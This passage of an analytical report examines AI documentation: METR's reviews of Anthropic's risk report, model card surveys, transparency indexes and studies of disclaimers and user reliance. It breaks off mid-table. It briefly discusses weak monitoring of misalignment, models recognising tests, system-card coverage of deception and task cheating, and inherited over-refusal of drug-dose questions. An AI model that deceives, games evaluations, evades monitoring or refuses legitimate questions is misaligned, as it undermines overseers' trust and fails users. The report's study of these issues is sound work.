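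METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training.

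How long the conclusion holds depends on the reason for it. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is roughly the chance that a model is badly misaligned, times the chance that such a model is capable of causing one, times the chance that safeguards fail to stop it. With invented figures of 20%, 5% and 50%, the result is 0.5%. If the next model is ten times as likely to be capable enough and nothing else changes, the result is 5%. A company with good evidence of alignment could keep the first figure low as its models improved. If the risk is low mainly because the model's abilities are limited, the company needs a new argument for each more capable model.

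This also explains how Jurkovic and colleagues could agree with the conclusion and still call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A best guess can be correct even when the evidence for it is poor. They were not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. If a method would give the same result whether the risk was high or low, that result is not evidence for either.

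Anthropic also gave them its internal version of the report, which included examples it had removed from the published one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. As well as protecting details, the redaction meant that somebody who read only the public report could reasonably have thought better of the monitoring than the full record justified.

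Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues report that they made minor changes, mostly to wording, after hearing from the company, and that none of their conclusions changed. The review records no other response from Anthropic, and this one leaves the main criticism unanswered in public. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), a commentary that also covers METR's objections, that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough. Anthropic's risk report could also be better than any other available and still be inadequate.

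On 5 November, METR published two documents about AI systems automating AI research. Anthropic gave it much greater access for these than it had before, including a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

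In exchange for access, METR had to keep some information secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions freely, and it had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

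| | October review | November documents |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misalignment | Automation of AI research |
| What METR saw | The internal risk report only | A private version of the report and extensive internal data |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| METR's view of the risk | Probably low, but the report could not confidently rule out misalignment | Low, but the models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

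Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since details of how a laboratory speeds up its research are commercially valuable to competitors and could speed up their research too. But the redactions leave readers of the November documents having to trust METR for much of what it concluded. That is better than having to trust the company, provided METR stays free to disagree. In both months METR disagreed with Anthropic on something important, and Anthropic let it say so.

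### An image classifier that outsiders praised

Most of the disclosures so far concern things a model did once or in an unusual test. In November 2026 OpenAI published a more traditional model card for a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. Technology companies and child-protection groups already compare uploads with a database of known illegal images. A classifier is meant to catch images that aren't yet in any database.

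Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcomed the card in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. Their co-author Margaret Mitchell led the original proposal for model cards. They write that platforms had depended on fewer than a handful of child-safety classifiers, and that the makers had published almost nothing about how well those classifiers worked. OpenAI described its model's structure, intended use, categories and data. It had trained and tested the model on restricted material from past cases through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American nonprofit.

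The card also reports precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged images that are abusive, and recall is the share of abusive images that the classifier flags. A platform can usually raise recall by lowering the score at which an image is flagged, but its reviewers will then have more innocent images to check. Without both figures, the platform has to choose that score largely by guesswork.

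OpenAI broke down the results by estimated age, race and sex, as Mitchell and colleagues had recommended in 2018, and found large differences by race.

| Race assigned to the child in abusive images | Flagged | Missed, per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 61.3% | 387 |
| Other reported groups | 84.5% to 90.3% | 97 to 155 |

The classifier was therefore about two and a half to four times as likely to miss an abusive image when its label identified the child as Black. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that if the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

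They also point out weaknesses in the evidence. American racial categories do not measure a child's appearance, so the figures cannot show whether darker skin or something else about those images causes the classifier's errors. OpenAI relies on other organisations for its data, and a classifier trained on a different collection, such as the British police database, could perform quite differently. The field has no agreed standards for these tests. Performance across age groups also needs improvement.

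They praised OpenAI for revealing the gap, and in the same article asked it to investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement. They noted that fear of criticism or legal liability discourages companies from publishing such figures, and that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers are better or worse because their makers publish no cards. Criticizing only OpenAI over the 61.3% would punish the one company that had published such a figure.

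Still, the card alone does not increase the number of children identified. A platform that reads it can lower its threshold or send more images to human reviewers to catch some of the cases the classifier would otherwise miss. Catching the rest depends on OpenAI and the organisations that hold the data. The developer's responsibility is unusually clear here because the people at risk are children who will never read the card and have no choice about which classifier a platform uses.

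### What Anthropic told investors and what it told users

American law requires a company to file a prospectus describing its risks to investors before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed one for its stock-market flotation, and risk factors take up pages 30 to 123 of the third amendment, filed on 17 November 2026.

In *This Week In AI Docs*, Brittney Ball (2026), who writes a newsletter on technical documentation, checked whether the same facts reached the people who use Claude. She chose six disclosures that could change a decision by a user, a parent or a business customer, and looked for each one in Anthropic's help pages, privacy pages and research posts. A disclosure scored two points if a page that users normally reach gave the same specific fact, one if users got a weaker version or would have had to find a research post, and none if it appeared only in the prospectus.

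Anthropic scored 6 out of 12. One disclosure earned full marks, four earned one point, and one earned nothing. The successful one was that Claude can state falsehoods with confidence, which the help page explains along with advice to check anything important. Most AI companies already admit this. Facts about Anthropic's own record travelled less well:

- The help page on age checks describes systems for detecting users under 18 and a process for verifying age. In the prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that minors have got past those systems.
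- Anthropic described its cybersecurity incidents, four of them by September, in a research post. The help pages that Ball examined dated from March and May, so they could not have mentioned it.

Her scoring strictly limited a research post to one point, even if it was more detailed than the prospectus. She says Anthropic lost points on two of the six disclosures because of this rule. Giving full credit for both would raise the score to 8 out of 12. She also chose the six herself, so the total is weak evidence about the other risks in those 94 pages. Her comparison of particular pages is more persuasive than the score because anyone can read the pages and check it.

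Part of the difference has an innocent explanation. Lawyers write risk factors to hold up in court if a shareholder sues, so they tend to include every danger they can think of, whereas a help page with 94 pages of warnings would be useless. But this cannot explain why the page on age checks leaves out a fact that is short and bears directly on what a parent is trying to find out.

The legal pressure here also differs from the kind Ramakrishnan describes. A company selling shares can face claims over what it left out, so it has a reason to be specific. As a result, investors can learn that the age checks have failed, while parents read only about how the checks are supposed to work. Anthropic could correct that by adding one sentence about the failures to the help page.

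## What published model cards contain

Researchers have repeatedly surveyed model cards, mostly on Hugging Face, to record whether each has a section on limitations, how long it is and which subjects it covers. The surveys include thousands of developers who never made the news, but they don't show whether a developer's statements are true or whether anybody reads them.

### Cards on Hugging Face in 2022

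*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the largest count, examined 74,970 model repositories that were on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, about 43%, had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The researchers then used software to search each card for keywords that indicated a particular section, such as "CO2" for environmental impact.

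| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

More than four in five cards had no section on limitations. Only about one in 13 of all repositories, including those without a card, had such a section. Developers of popular models included one more often, but most still left it out. The keyword search may have missed some limitations that developers described in unusual words, so the true share of cards that describe limitations could be somewhat higher.

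Reluctance to admit faults may not be the only reason for the gap. In Hugging Face's research, users found the sections on limitations and uses the hardest to write. Software can write other parts of a card, and about 85% of the environmental sections matched the template text of two model-building tools. The share of cards with a training section was rising by 0.2% a week, while the shares with limitations and evaluation sections were falling.

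Liang and colleagues also sorted the sentences in each section by topic. Among completed limitations sections, 30.1% discussed limits of the data, such as bias or poor coverage, and 27.2% discussed limits of the model. Only 11.6% (roughly 650 cards, or 2% of the total) contained a disclaimer, for example that the model was "not intended for production".

Among the top 100 cards, 89.2% of completed limitations sections had a disclaimer, a far higher share than among all cards, but the shares that discussed data and model limits were similar. This gives some support to critics who see disclaimers as a way to pass on blame. However, developers of popular models have more users to protect, and they were also about three times as likely to include an evaluation section.

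Warnings against particular uses were rare. Among completed sections on uses, 58.2% described what the model was for and 8.1% covered misapplications, such as malicious use or use in high-stakes decisions. Where developers did report test results, they usually gave one figure for the whole test set instead of separate figures for subsets of the data.

A smaller study, *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023), used human readers instead of software. It found in July 2022 that 60.38% of 55,280 models on Hugging Face had no card. Two of the researchers then read a random sample of 378 cards and checked whether the text in each section matched its heading.

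In 21.6% of the cards, the text under "Model Details" did not match what the standard requires there, compared with an average of 2.3% across all types of section. Blank sections were more common. About 52% of the cards had a heading for intended use, but 31% of the cards had the heading with nothing under it. Counting headings would therefore overstate the share of cards with any text on intended use, which was only about 21%.

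Only one card in the sample had a section on ethical considerations, and only one had a section on caveats and recommendations. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues cite a model that writes tweets in the style of Mike Pence, the former US vice president. Its card has neither section, although someone who used the model in a product could face legal trouble.

Both studies describe Hugging Face before ChatGPT was released, when it was much smaller. It had about 350,000 models by the time Lang Oreamuno and colleagues published, more than six times as many as when they took their sample.

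### Mentioning a limitation and describing it

A card for the invented skin-lesion classifier could warn that "accuracy may vary by skin type" or report the measured accuracy on darker skin, 72%. Either would count as a limitations section, but only the measured figure would help a clinic decide which patients to refer elsewhere.

In December 2025, *AI Transparency Atlas* classified the contents of 100 Hugging Face model cards as detailed, mentioned only or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing needs and test scores, usually in detail. About 65% covered safety tests, and about 60% covered out-of-scope uses. Developers often mentioned limitations, bias and safety tests but rarely described them in depth.

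These shares are much higher than those from 2022, but they do not establish that practice has improved. The researchers chose the 100 cards to cover a range of models, and they counted a topic as present even if the card covered it only superficially.

The 100 cards also had 947 different section names, including 97 for sections on how to use the model. A person comparing two cards has to work out which sections correspond, and a program that searches for one heading will miss the same kind of information under other headings.

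The same researchers had three language models score the public documentation of 50 AI models, and took the majority verdict on each topic. Coverage of hallucinations, meaning invented facts, was worth up to four points per model, and the 50 models lost 124 of the 200 possible points. They lost 148 of 200 on deceptive behaviour, though some of them process images, and it may not make sense to test such models for deception.

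In July 2025, *Model Cards Revisited* compared model cards with what ethicists and regulators ask for. It drew 43 requirements from three documentation formats and 26 AI ethics guidelines, then looked for them in ten cards. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five were for models then popular on Hugging Face.

The five praised cards met 13 of the requirements between them, and the five popular ones met 11. Nearly all the developers described intended uses, but fewer covered limitations or inappropriate uses. Only one reported an outside audit. None explained how they had made trade-offs between goals such as accuracy and fairness.

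Ten cards are too few to estimate how common any of this is, and some of the requirements are demanding. A single guideline, for instance, asks developers to specify how long they will keep a model safe and secure. The more useful finding may be that the original model card format covers only 20 of the 43 requirements. A developer who completed every part of it would fall well short, so some of the gap comes from the template rather than from developers' carelessness.

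### What large companies disclose

The main measure of what large companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began in 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from sources of training data to the enforcement of usage policies. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public information. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

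| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The averages rose sharply and then fell, but changes in method make them hard to compare across years. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, and the researchers made several others stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now it must list those it specifically trained for. The rise in 2024 also owed a lot to companies submitting their own reports for the first time, which let them reveal new facts.

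Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges the new criteria but still concludes that individual companies have become significantly less transparent, citing Meta's fall from 60 to 31. Because the criteria changed, a lower score alone cannot prove this. Better evidence is information that a company has stopped publishing. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest.

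The index no longer has a separate category for limitations. Wan and colleagues merged them into a category for risks, in which companies scored 32% on average. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM released enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help sell a model, while risk results may invite lawsuits. Ramakrishnan has the same concern about liability.

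Companies did much better on use restrictions. All 13 disclosed who may use their models and which uses they allow or prohibit. These are two of the five usage policy indicators, and they raised the category's average score to 69%. On the other three, which cover how a company enforces its policy, how often it does so and whether the rules vary by region, companies earned about half the available points.

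Companies thus list banned uses more consistently than they explain how their models fail. This doesn't prove that they want to avoid responsibility, because any company that sells a service needs terms, and a list of banned uses is easy to write, whereas a risk test takes time and may turn out badly. A company also earns the same point on the index whether or not it enforces its list.

### Why system cards are hard to compare

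The system cards of leading developers are too long, the opposite problem to the blank sections on Hugging Face. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) gathered 22 recent model and system cards and related documents, totalling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or just over two hours of reading at 250 words a minute. The average Hugging Face card in 2022 had 191 words.

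Anthropic's cards were the longest on average. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index accompanying the article, lists OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, at 28,000 words. New cards appear so often that *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's September card, focuses on changes since earlier ones.

Length would matter less if every company covered the same ground in the same order. *AI Transparency Atlas* describes how five developers' documents differed in late 2025:

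| Model | What the developer emphasised |
|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 3 | Training data, architecture, sustainability and severe risks |
| xAI's Grok 4.1 | Refusals, resistance to attacks and help with dangerous tasks |
| Meta's Llama 4 | Environmental footprint, safeguards and later retraining |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | Testing by outside groups, biology, cybersecurity and deception |
| Anthropic's Claude 4.5 | Autonomous actions, cheating on tasks, the model's inner workings and its welfare |

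A customer cannot compare the documents to find out which of these models is most likely to deceive a user. Campsie and colleagues point out that even when two companies report the same test, they may have used different versions of it, given their models different tools, or let them reason for different lengths of time. Scores on older tests have also bunched near the maximum, where small differences mean little. Newer tests are harder, but older models have no scores on them.

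Companies often compare a model only with their own earlier ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, a short companion to the GPT-6 Astra card, reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests. This helps a customer decide whether to upgrade, but not whether to choose OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic supports its assessment of Claude Opus 5 partly by comparing the model with Claude Fable 5, which it had rated as a very low alignment risk. Readers of the Opus 5 card need the Fable 5 card to judge that comparison, and a mistake in the earlier assessment would weaken the later one.

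The most important properties may be the hardest to compare, since models can recognise tests. OpenAI expanded its account of what its alignment tests could establish six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and clarified which tests it had built after training the model. People who read the card on the first day lacked some of these substantial caveats. A count based only on whether the card discussed limitations would have given both versions the same score.

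Counting what a card includes does not reveal errors either. Two days after publishing its June 2026 card, Anthropic corrected three sections in which figures were labeled Mythos instead of Fable. Readers could have attributed results to the wrong product, but the card was as complete before the correction as after it.

A company's ranking also depends heavily on the checklist. xAI scored 14 out of 100 in the 2025 transparency index, the joint lowest, but about 80% in *AI Transparency Atlas*, published the same month. The index assessed Grok 3 and has 34 indicators on data, computing power and other inputs, while *AI Transparency Atlas* includes later models and gives 45% of its weight to safety tests and severe risks. Neither score is wrong, but either one alone could easily mislead a reader about the company. Campsie and colleagues wrote that the first Grok model with extensive documentation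 was Grok 4.6, which came out in August 2026.

Finally, public information can be very hard to find. Wan and colleagues searched both by hand and with an AI agent for information on the six companies that did not submit reports to the index. The agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on eight. A hospital choosing a model will probably overlook more than these experts did after weeks of work.

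### Cards for people who adapt open-weight models

System cards mostly cover models that a company runs itself. A developer who downloads an open-weight model and retrains it needs to know what the model has inherited and whether its safety training will still work afterward. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a position paper from August 2026, argues that today's cards do not provide this information.

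One study examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all (99.6%) had a card, 75.2% had some safety information, and only 21.2% had a usage policy that the card or licence referred to.

Among the top 500 models, popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety terms a card contained. Liang and colleagues had found that the most popular models had fuller cards, but their comparison covered every card on the site, including those of models that hardly anyone used. The developer mattered more than popularity. Cards from Meta and Google contained many safety terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained relatively few. The counts are rough, since a word such as "nuclear" could appear in a warning or in a list of subjects the model covers.

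The paper's argument depends more on what the cards omit than on these counts. One complaint is that developers write warnings nobody can act on. A card might say that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing the tests, the failures or the kinds of request that caused them. Someone who retrains the model then has no test to repeat and cannot easily tell whether it has become less safe.

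The paper calls another gap "hidden heritage". Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, or use another model's judgements to teach it how to behave. The new model may pick up the older one's biases and patterns of refusal. Suppose a company builds a medical chatbot on an open-weight model trained on a third model's answers. If the chatbot refuses reasonable questions about drug doses and the open-weight model's card omits the source of its training data, the company can't tell from the card where the problem began or which other models might share it.

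The rules on use are also scattered. About 61% of the 500 models have permissive open-source licences, which allow use for any purpose. Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample, and Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the cards nor the licences mention it.

The researchers propose a "safety card" that would name the models and synthetic data used to build a new model, and describe how it failed under realistic attempts at misuse. They would also attach a standard usage policy to a licence written for AI models, so that the documents no longer contradict one another.

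One objection to model cards is that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, cost a lot and seldom inform anyone. One reply is that those notices are for ordinary consumers, while people who read model cards have technical skills. This is plausible for a company with its own engineers, but anyone can download these models, and even a skilled developer may be too busy to read the card.

Another objection is that developers will present their own models favourably. The researchers think this would be harder if the card, policy and licence all had to agree. This is a weak check, because a developer can repeat the same flattering claim in all three. The outside audits that the researchers also suggest are a better answer to the objection.

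Even a more detailed model card may be lost when someone retrains a model and uploads the result under a new name. The researchers suggest that hosting sites could automatically carry over the original information in machine-readable form. They do not claim to know whether better documentation would reduce misuse, and they call for experiments on how developers respond to it.

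## Whether documentation changes what developers and users do

A model card can change behaviour only if somebody finds it, understands it and acts on it. Researchers have tested these steps separately, mostly in small studies. So far, information about a particular model or answer has worked somewhat better than general warnings.

### Adding cards to undocumented models

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment with model cards in November 2022. They chose 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face. All dated from 2021 or 2022 and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model, averaging about 597 words. For comparison, the team randomly picked 92 models that met the same conditions and did not change their documentation.

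The researchers then compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after the new card appeared. They subtracted the change in the comparison group to remove any trend that affected both groups.

| Cards added | Models given cards | Change in their downloads | Change in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 7 November | 26 | +2.2% | +2.4% |
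| Week of 14 November | 16 | +29.0% | No significant change |

The paper's abstract describes a moderate increase in downloads. Across all 42 models, the average increase was about 12%, but all of it came from the smaller batch, where the 95% confidence interval for the increase was 10.6% to 47.5%. Downloads in the larger batch rose no more than those of models without cards.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because the holiday fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and should have affected the comparison models too. They also acknowledge that the sample was small. With only 16 models in the second batch, a few that became popular for other reasons could have produced much of the rise.

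Even a reliable increase in downloads would not mean that people were choosing more suitable models. A card with installation instructions will attract users whether or not the model suits them. If downloads are the measure, a card counts as failing when readers learn from it that the model is wrong for them and look elsewhere.

Suppose a model has 1,000 downloads a week, 200 of them by people who want it for tasks it does poorly. After a 29% rise, it has 1,290. Poorly matched downloads rise to 258 if their share stays at 20%, but fall to 129 if the new card halves that share. In the earlier model of a notice's effects, a 29% rise in use increases total harm unless the card also reduces the harm per use by at least 22.5%.

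If the effect is real, developers have a selfish reason to write a card, though not necessarily to describe limitations in it. The experiment tested whole cards, so it cannot show which sections attracted users.

### What readers understand

Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten experts in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics for *Interactive Model Cards*. All ten doubted that a non-expert would understand a standard model card or know how to act on it. The researchers then showed a standard card to 20 analysts who used machine learning at work but had no formal training in it.

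The card described a model for sentiment analysis, which labels text as positive or negative. Almost half the analysts could not say correctly what the model did. Four thought it was a general text classifier, and one mistook a dataset for the model. Three of those who answered correctly were not confident. Part of the difficulty was that the model was adapted from another, so readers had to combine information from two cards. Many models on Hugging Face are adaptations, so this problem is probably common.

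The analysts also struggled with the warnings. One agreed that unintended uses mattered but asked, "how would I know what [is] unintended?" Another expected to lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds of searching for information. Someone reading 250 words a minute would read about 125 to 170 words in that time, fewer than the average Hugging Face card contained in 2022.

Crisan and colleagues had built an interactive card as an alternative. It started with a plain summary, broke down the model's results by group and let readers try their own sentences. It also warned readers when a group was too small to give a reliable result. Eighteen of the 20 analysts found it easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work.

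These opinions probably overstate the new design's benefits. Every analyst saw the standard card first, so they already knew something about the model when they reached the interactive one, and the interviewers were asking about their own team's prototype. The finding that analysts misunderstood the standard card is stronger evidence because it is based on what they could do rather than what they liked. Several of the improvements also don't require interactivity. For example, any developer could put a one-sentence description of the model's task at the top of a card.

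The new card helped less with ethics. It included test sentences about sensitive characteristics such as race, but only four analysts said these could start a discussion. Two worried that more guidance on safety and ethics would give readers a false sense of security.

### Fewer disclaimers in medical answers

People who ask a chatbot for medical advice are unlikely to read its system card first. A warning in the answer is much harder to miss, but such warnings have become rare by one measure. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models from five companies 500 medical questions, three times each. They searched the answers for statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 12.4%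 for models released in 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The yearly averages also combine companies with very different rates. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 2.5%.

Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure does not match their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin photographs. Even if the other three models gave almost none, the 2025 average would be about 10%, which is still a fall from 2023 but a much smaller one.

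They also did not count advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer. Such advice tells the reader what to do next rather than describing the model. An answer without a disclaimer can therefore still be cautious, and the fall in disclaimers does not by itself mean that models stopped sending people to a doctor.

Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, recorded disclaimers and referrals separately in 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. They found that many models answered clinicians as a colleague might, but gave patients and relatives simpler, more hedged advice.

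Companies have not explained why disclaimers declined. The MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, quoted in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, thinks companies may have removed them to win users' trust: "It's increasing the usage." Disclaimers may also have become less necessary as models improved. Sharma and colleagues found that models that interpreted medical images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). But newer models were both more accurate and less likely to include disclaimers, so the correlation cannot show whether companies cut disclaimers because performance had improved or for commercial reasons during the same years.

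### Whether warnings reduce misplaced reliance

The decline in disclaimers matters less if they never worked. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested a general warning in a randomised trial and concluded that it failed. One likely reason is that such a warning applies equally to every answer, so it does not help readers decide which ones to check.

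*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) makes the stronger claim that disclaimers can increase trust, but its evidence is weaker. Fifty-two people rated short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI that had either no disclaimer or one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.40 when it was bold and 3.12 when there was none. The differences between the four versions were not statistically significant.

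People rated the influence of a disclaimer that did not exist at 3.12 on average, which suggests that these ratings are weak evidence of real influence. The claim about increased trust rests on written comments, including one from a person who thought the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. Todkar also did not test whether people could tell true paragraphs from false ones, so their average trust of 3.94 out of 5 may have been justified.

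A broader review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), covers chatbots that organisations provide for their customers or staff. It found that warning labels may be a weak safeguard, according to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026). One study in the review followed 77 people as they answered a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a chatbot that gave plausible false information. Those who relied on it too heavily often copied whole paragraphs and skipped reading the task carefully. They also accepted false information despite hesitating over it, so a warning that only made them hesitate would not have stopped them.

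Other ways of informing users look more promising. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's answers in advance so they could control which were wrong and what participants saw alongside them.

| Feature of Theta's answer | Reliance on correct answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
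|---|---|---|
| An explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Sources | Rose, but by less | Fell |

People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. The experiment apparently did not include disclaimers, so it cannot show that sources work better than warnings. But sources reduced trust in wrong answers without reducing it in right ones, as a good warning should. They also give readers something to check immediately.

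Training has limits too. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. They worked through six invented cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT's suggestions, and about 70% did so. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for one group, and those physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial cannot show how much the course helped, because all 44 physicians had taken it, but the course did not stop the errors from misleading them. A one-line warning under a chat window would probably not protect patients better.

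### What documentation does for developers

Developers also read documentation, often about data that somebody else collected. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested whether a datasheet, which describes a dataset's origin and contents, helps developers notice ethical problems.

Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers and students an imaginary request from a chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras, then to recognise repeat offenders and predict suspicious behaviour. All the participants saw a sample of 171 photographs, of which about 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared white. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. Participants had about 25 minutes to plan the work while thinking aloud, and Boyd raised ethics only at the end of the interview that followed.

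| When participants first mentioned an ethical problem | With a datasheet (11) | Without (12) |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| After the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The one person who never mentioned a problem had been given a datasheet but had not read it. The result favours datasheets, 64% to 33%, but the sample is very small. If datasheets made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 22% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

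The datasheet also revealed part of the answer by stating that the photographs came from a website whose users were mainly white and male, and that the people pictured had not necessarily agreed to publication. Four of the seven participants raised their first problem while reading it. Documentation is supposed to work this way, but the result depends on an author who knows about the problems and is willing to describe them.

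One participant at first dismissed much of the datasheet as irrelevant to the job. After reading that nobody had analysed how the dataset's use might affect the people in it, the participant said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". In this case it was useful to disclose that the analysis had not been done, and a developer who leaves that field blank may withhold information that would make a colleague stop.

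Developers who notice a problem still have to act on it. Some participants suggested changes to the project, but nobody had to build the system or refuse a client. Boyd also ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were in the news. That could have made participants in both groups more alert to these problems than usual.

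### Why developers leave limits out

Fewer studies have interviewed developers than have counted their model cards. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* drew on interviews with 14 practitioners at one large technology company, who tried answering a datasheet's questions. It noted that little research had examined whether such formats suit the people who have to write and read them.

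Time is one obstacle to good documentation. An expert interviewed by Crisan and colleagues blamed uninformative model cards on how difficult they are to make. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* similarly describes writing them as slow, mentally demanding work that developers often give low priority.

In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, the writer took an average of 40 minutes per card. At that rate, writing cards for all of the roughly 43,000 repositories that lacked one in October 2022 would have taken one person about 28,600 hours, or some 14 years of full-time work. Forty minutes is not much for the developer of a single model, but testing the model takes longer. Nobody can measure a classifier's accuracy separately for each group of patients in 40 minutes, particularly if they first have to collect the images.

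The Partnership on AI and Rodriguez and colleagues, writing as informed outsiders, describe fear of rejection, criticism or lawsuits as another obstacle. A developer who omitted a fault for legal reasons is unlikely to admit it in an interview, so interviews will tend to overstate the role of lack of time and understate that of fear.

People may also assume that the task belongs to someone else. One of Boyd's participants, on reaching the datasheet's section on confidentiality, joked that the researcher would take care of it. Another thought that because a datasheet existed, someone had probably already discussed the concerns. An analyst who spoke to Crisan and colleagues thought that users, not the person who supplied the model, were responsible for knowing what they were doing. These are only a few remarks, but they suggest how people could fail to report a limit they know about or ignore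 one that has been reported.

### Cards written by language models

If lack of time is the main obstacle, software might remove it. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* tested this on 48 popular models with detailed cards. The researchers hid each card and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write a new one from the model's other files and any associated paper. They told it to cite a source for every fact and to write "Insufficient information" where the files did not contain enough.

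Other language models then checked the results. They found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards, and one to three incorrect sections in each of the other 22. In about 60% of the errors, the card did not match the source it cited, for example on the size of a dataset. Another 23% were claims that Gemini had made up or inferred without support. In the rest, the checkers could not confirm the citation.

These results are encouraging but probably too favourable. One of the two main checkers was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may have rated its own output too highly, and no person confirmed whether the flagged statements were wrong. The 48 models were also unusually well documented. Associated papers were the most important input, and many models without cards have no paper either.

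The generated cards had more gaps in some of the sections that matter most for safety.

| Section | Empty in the original cards (of 48) | Empty in the generated cards (of 48) |
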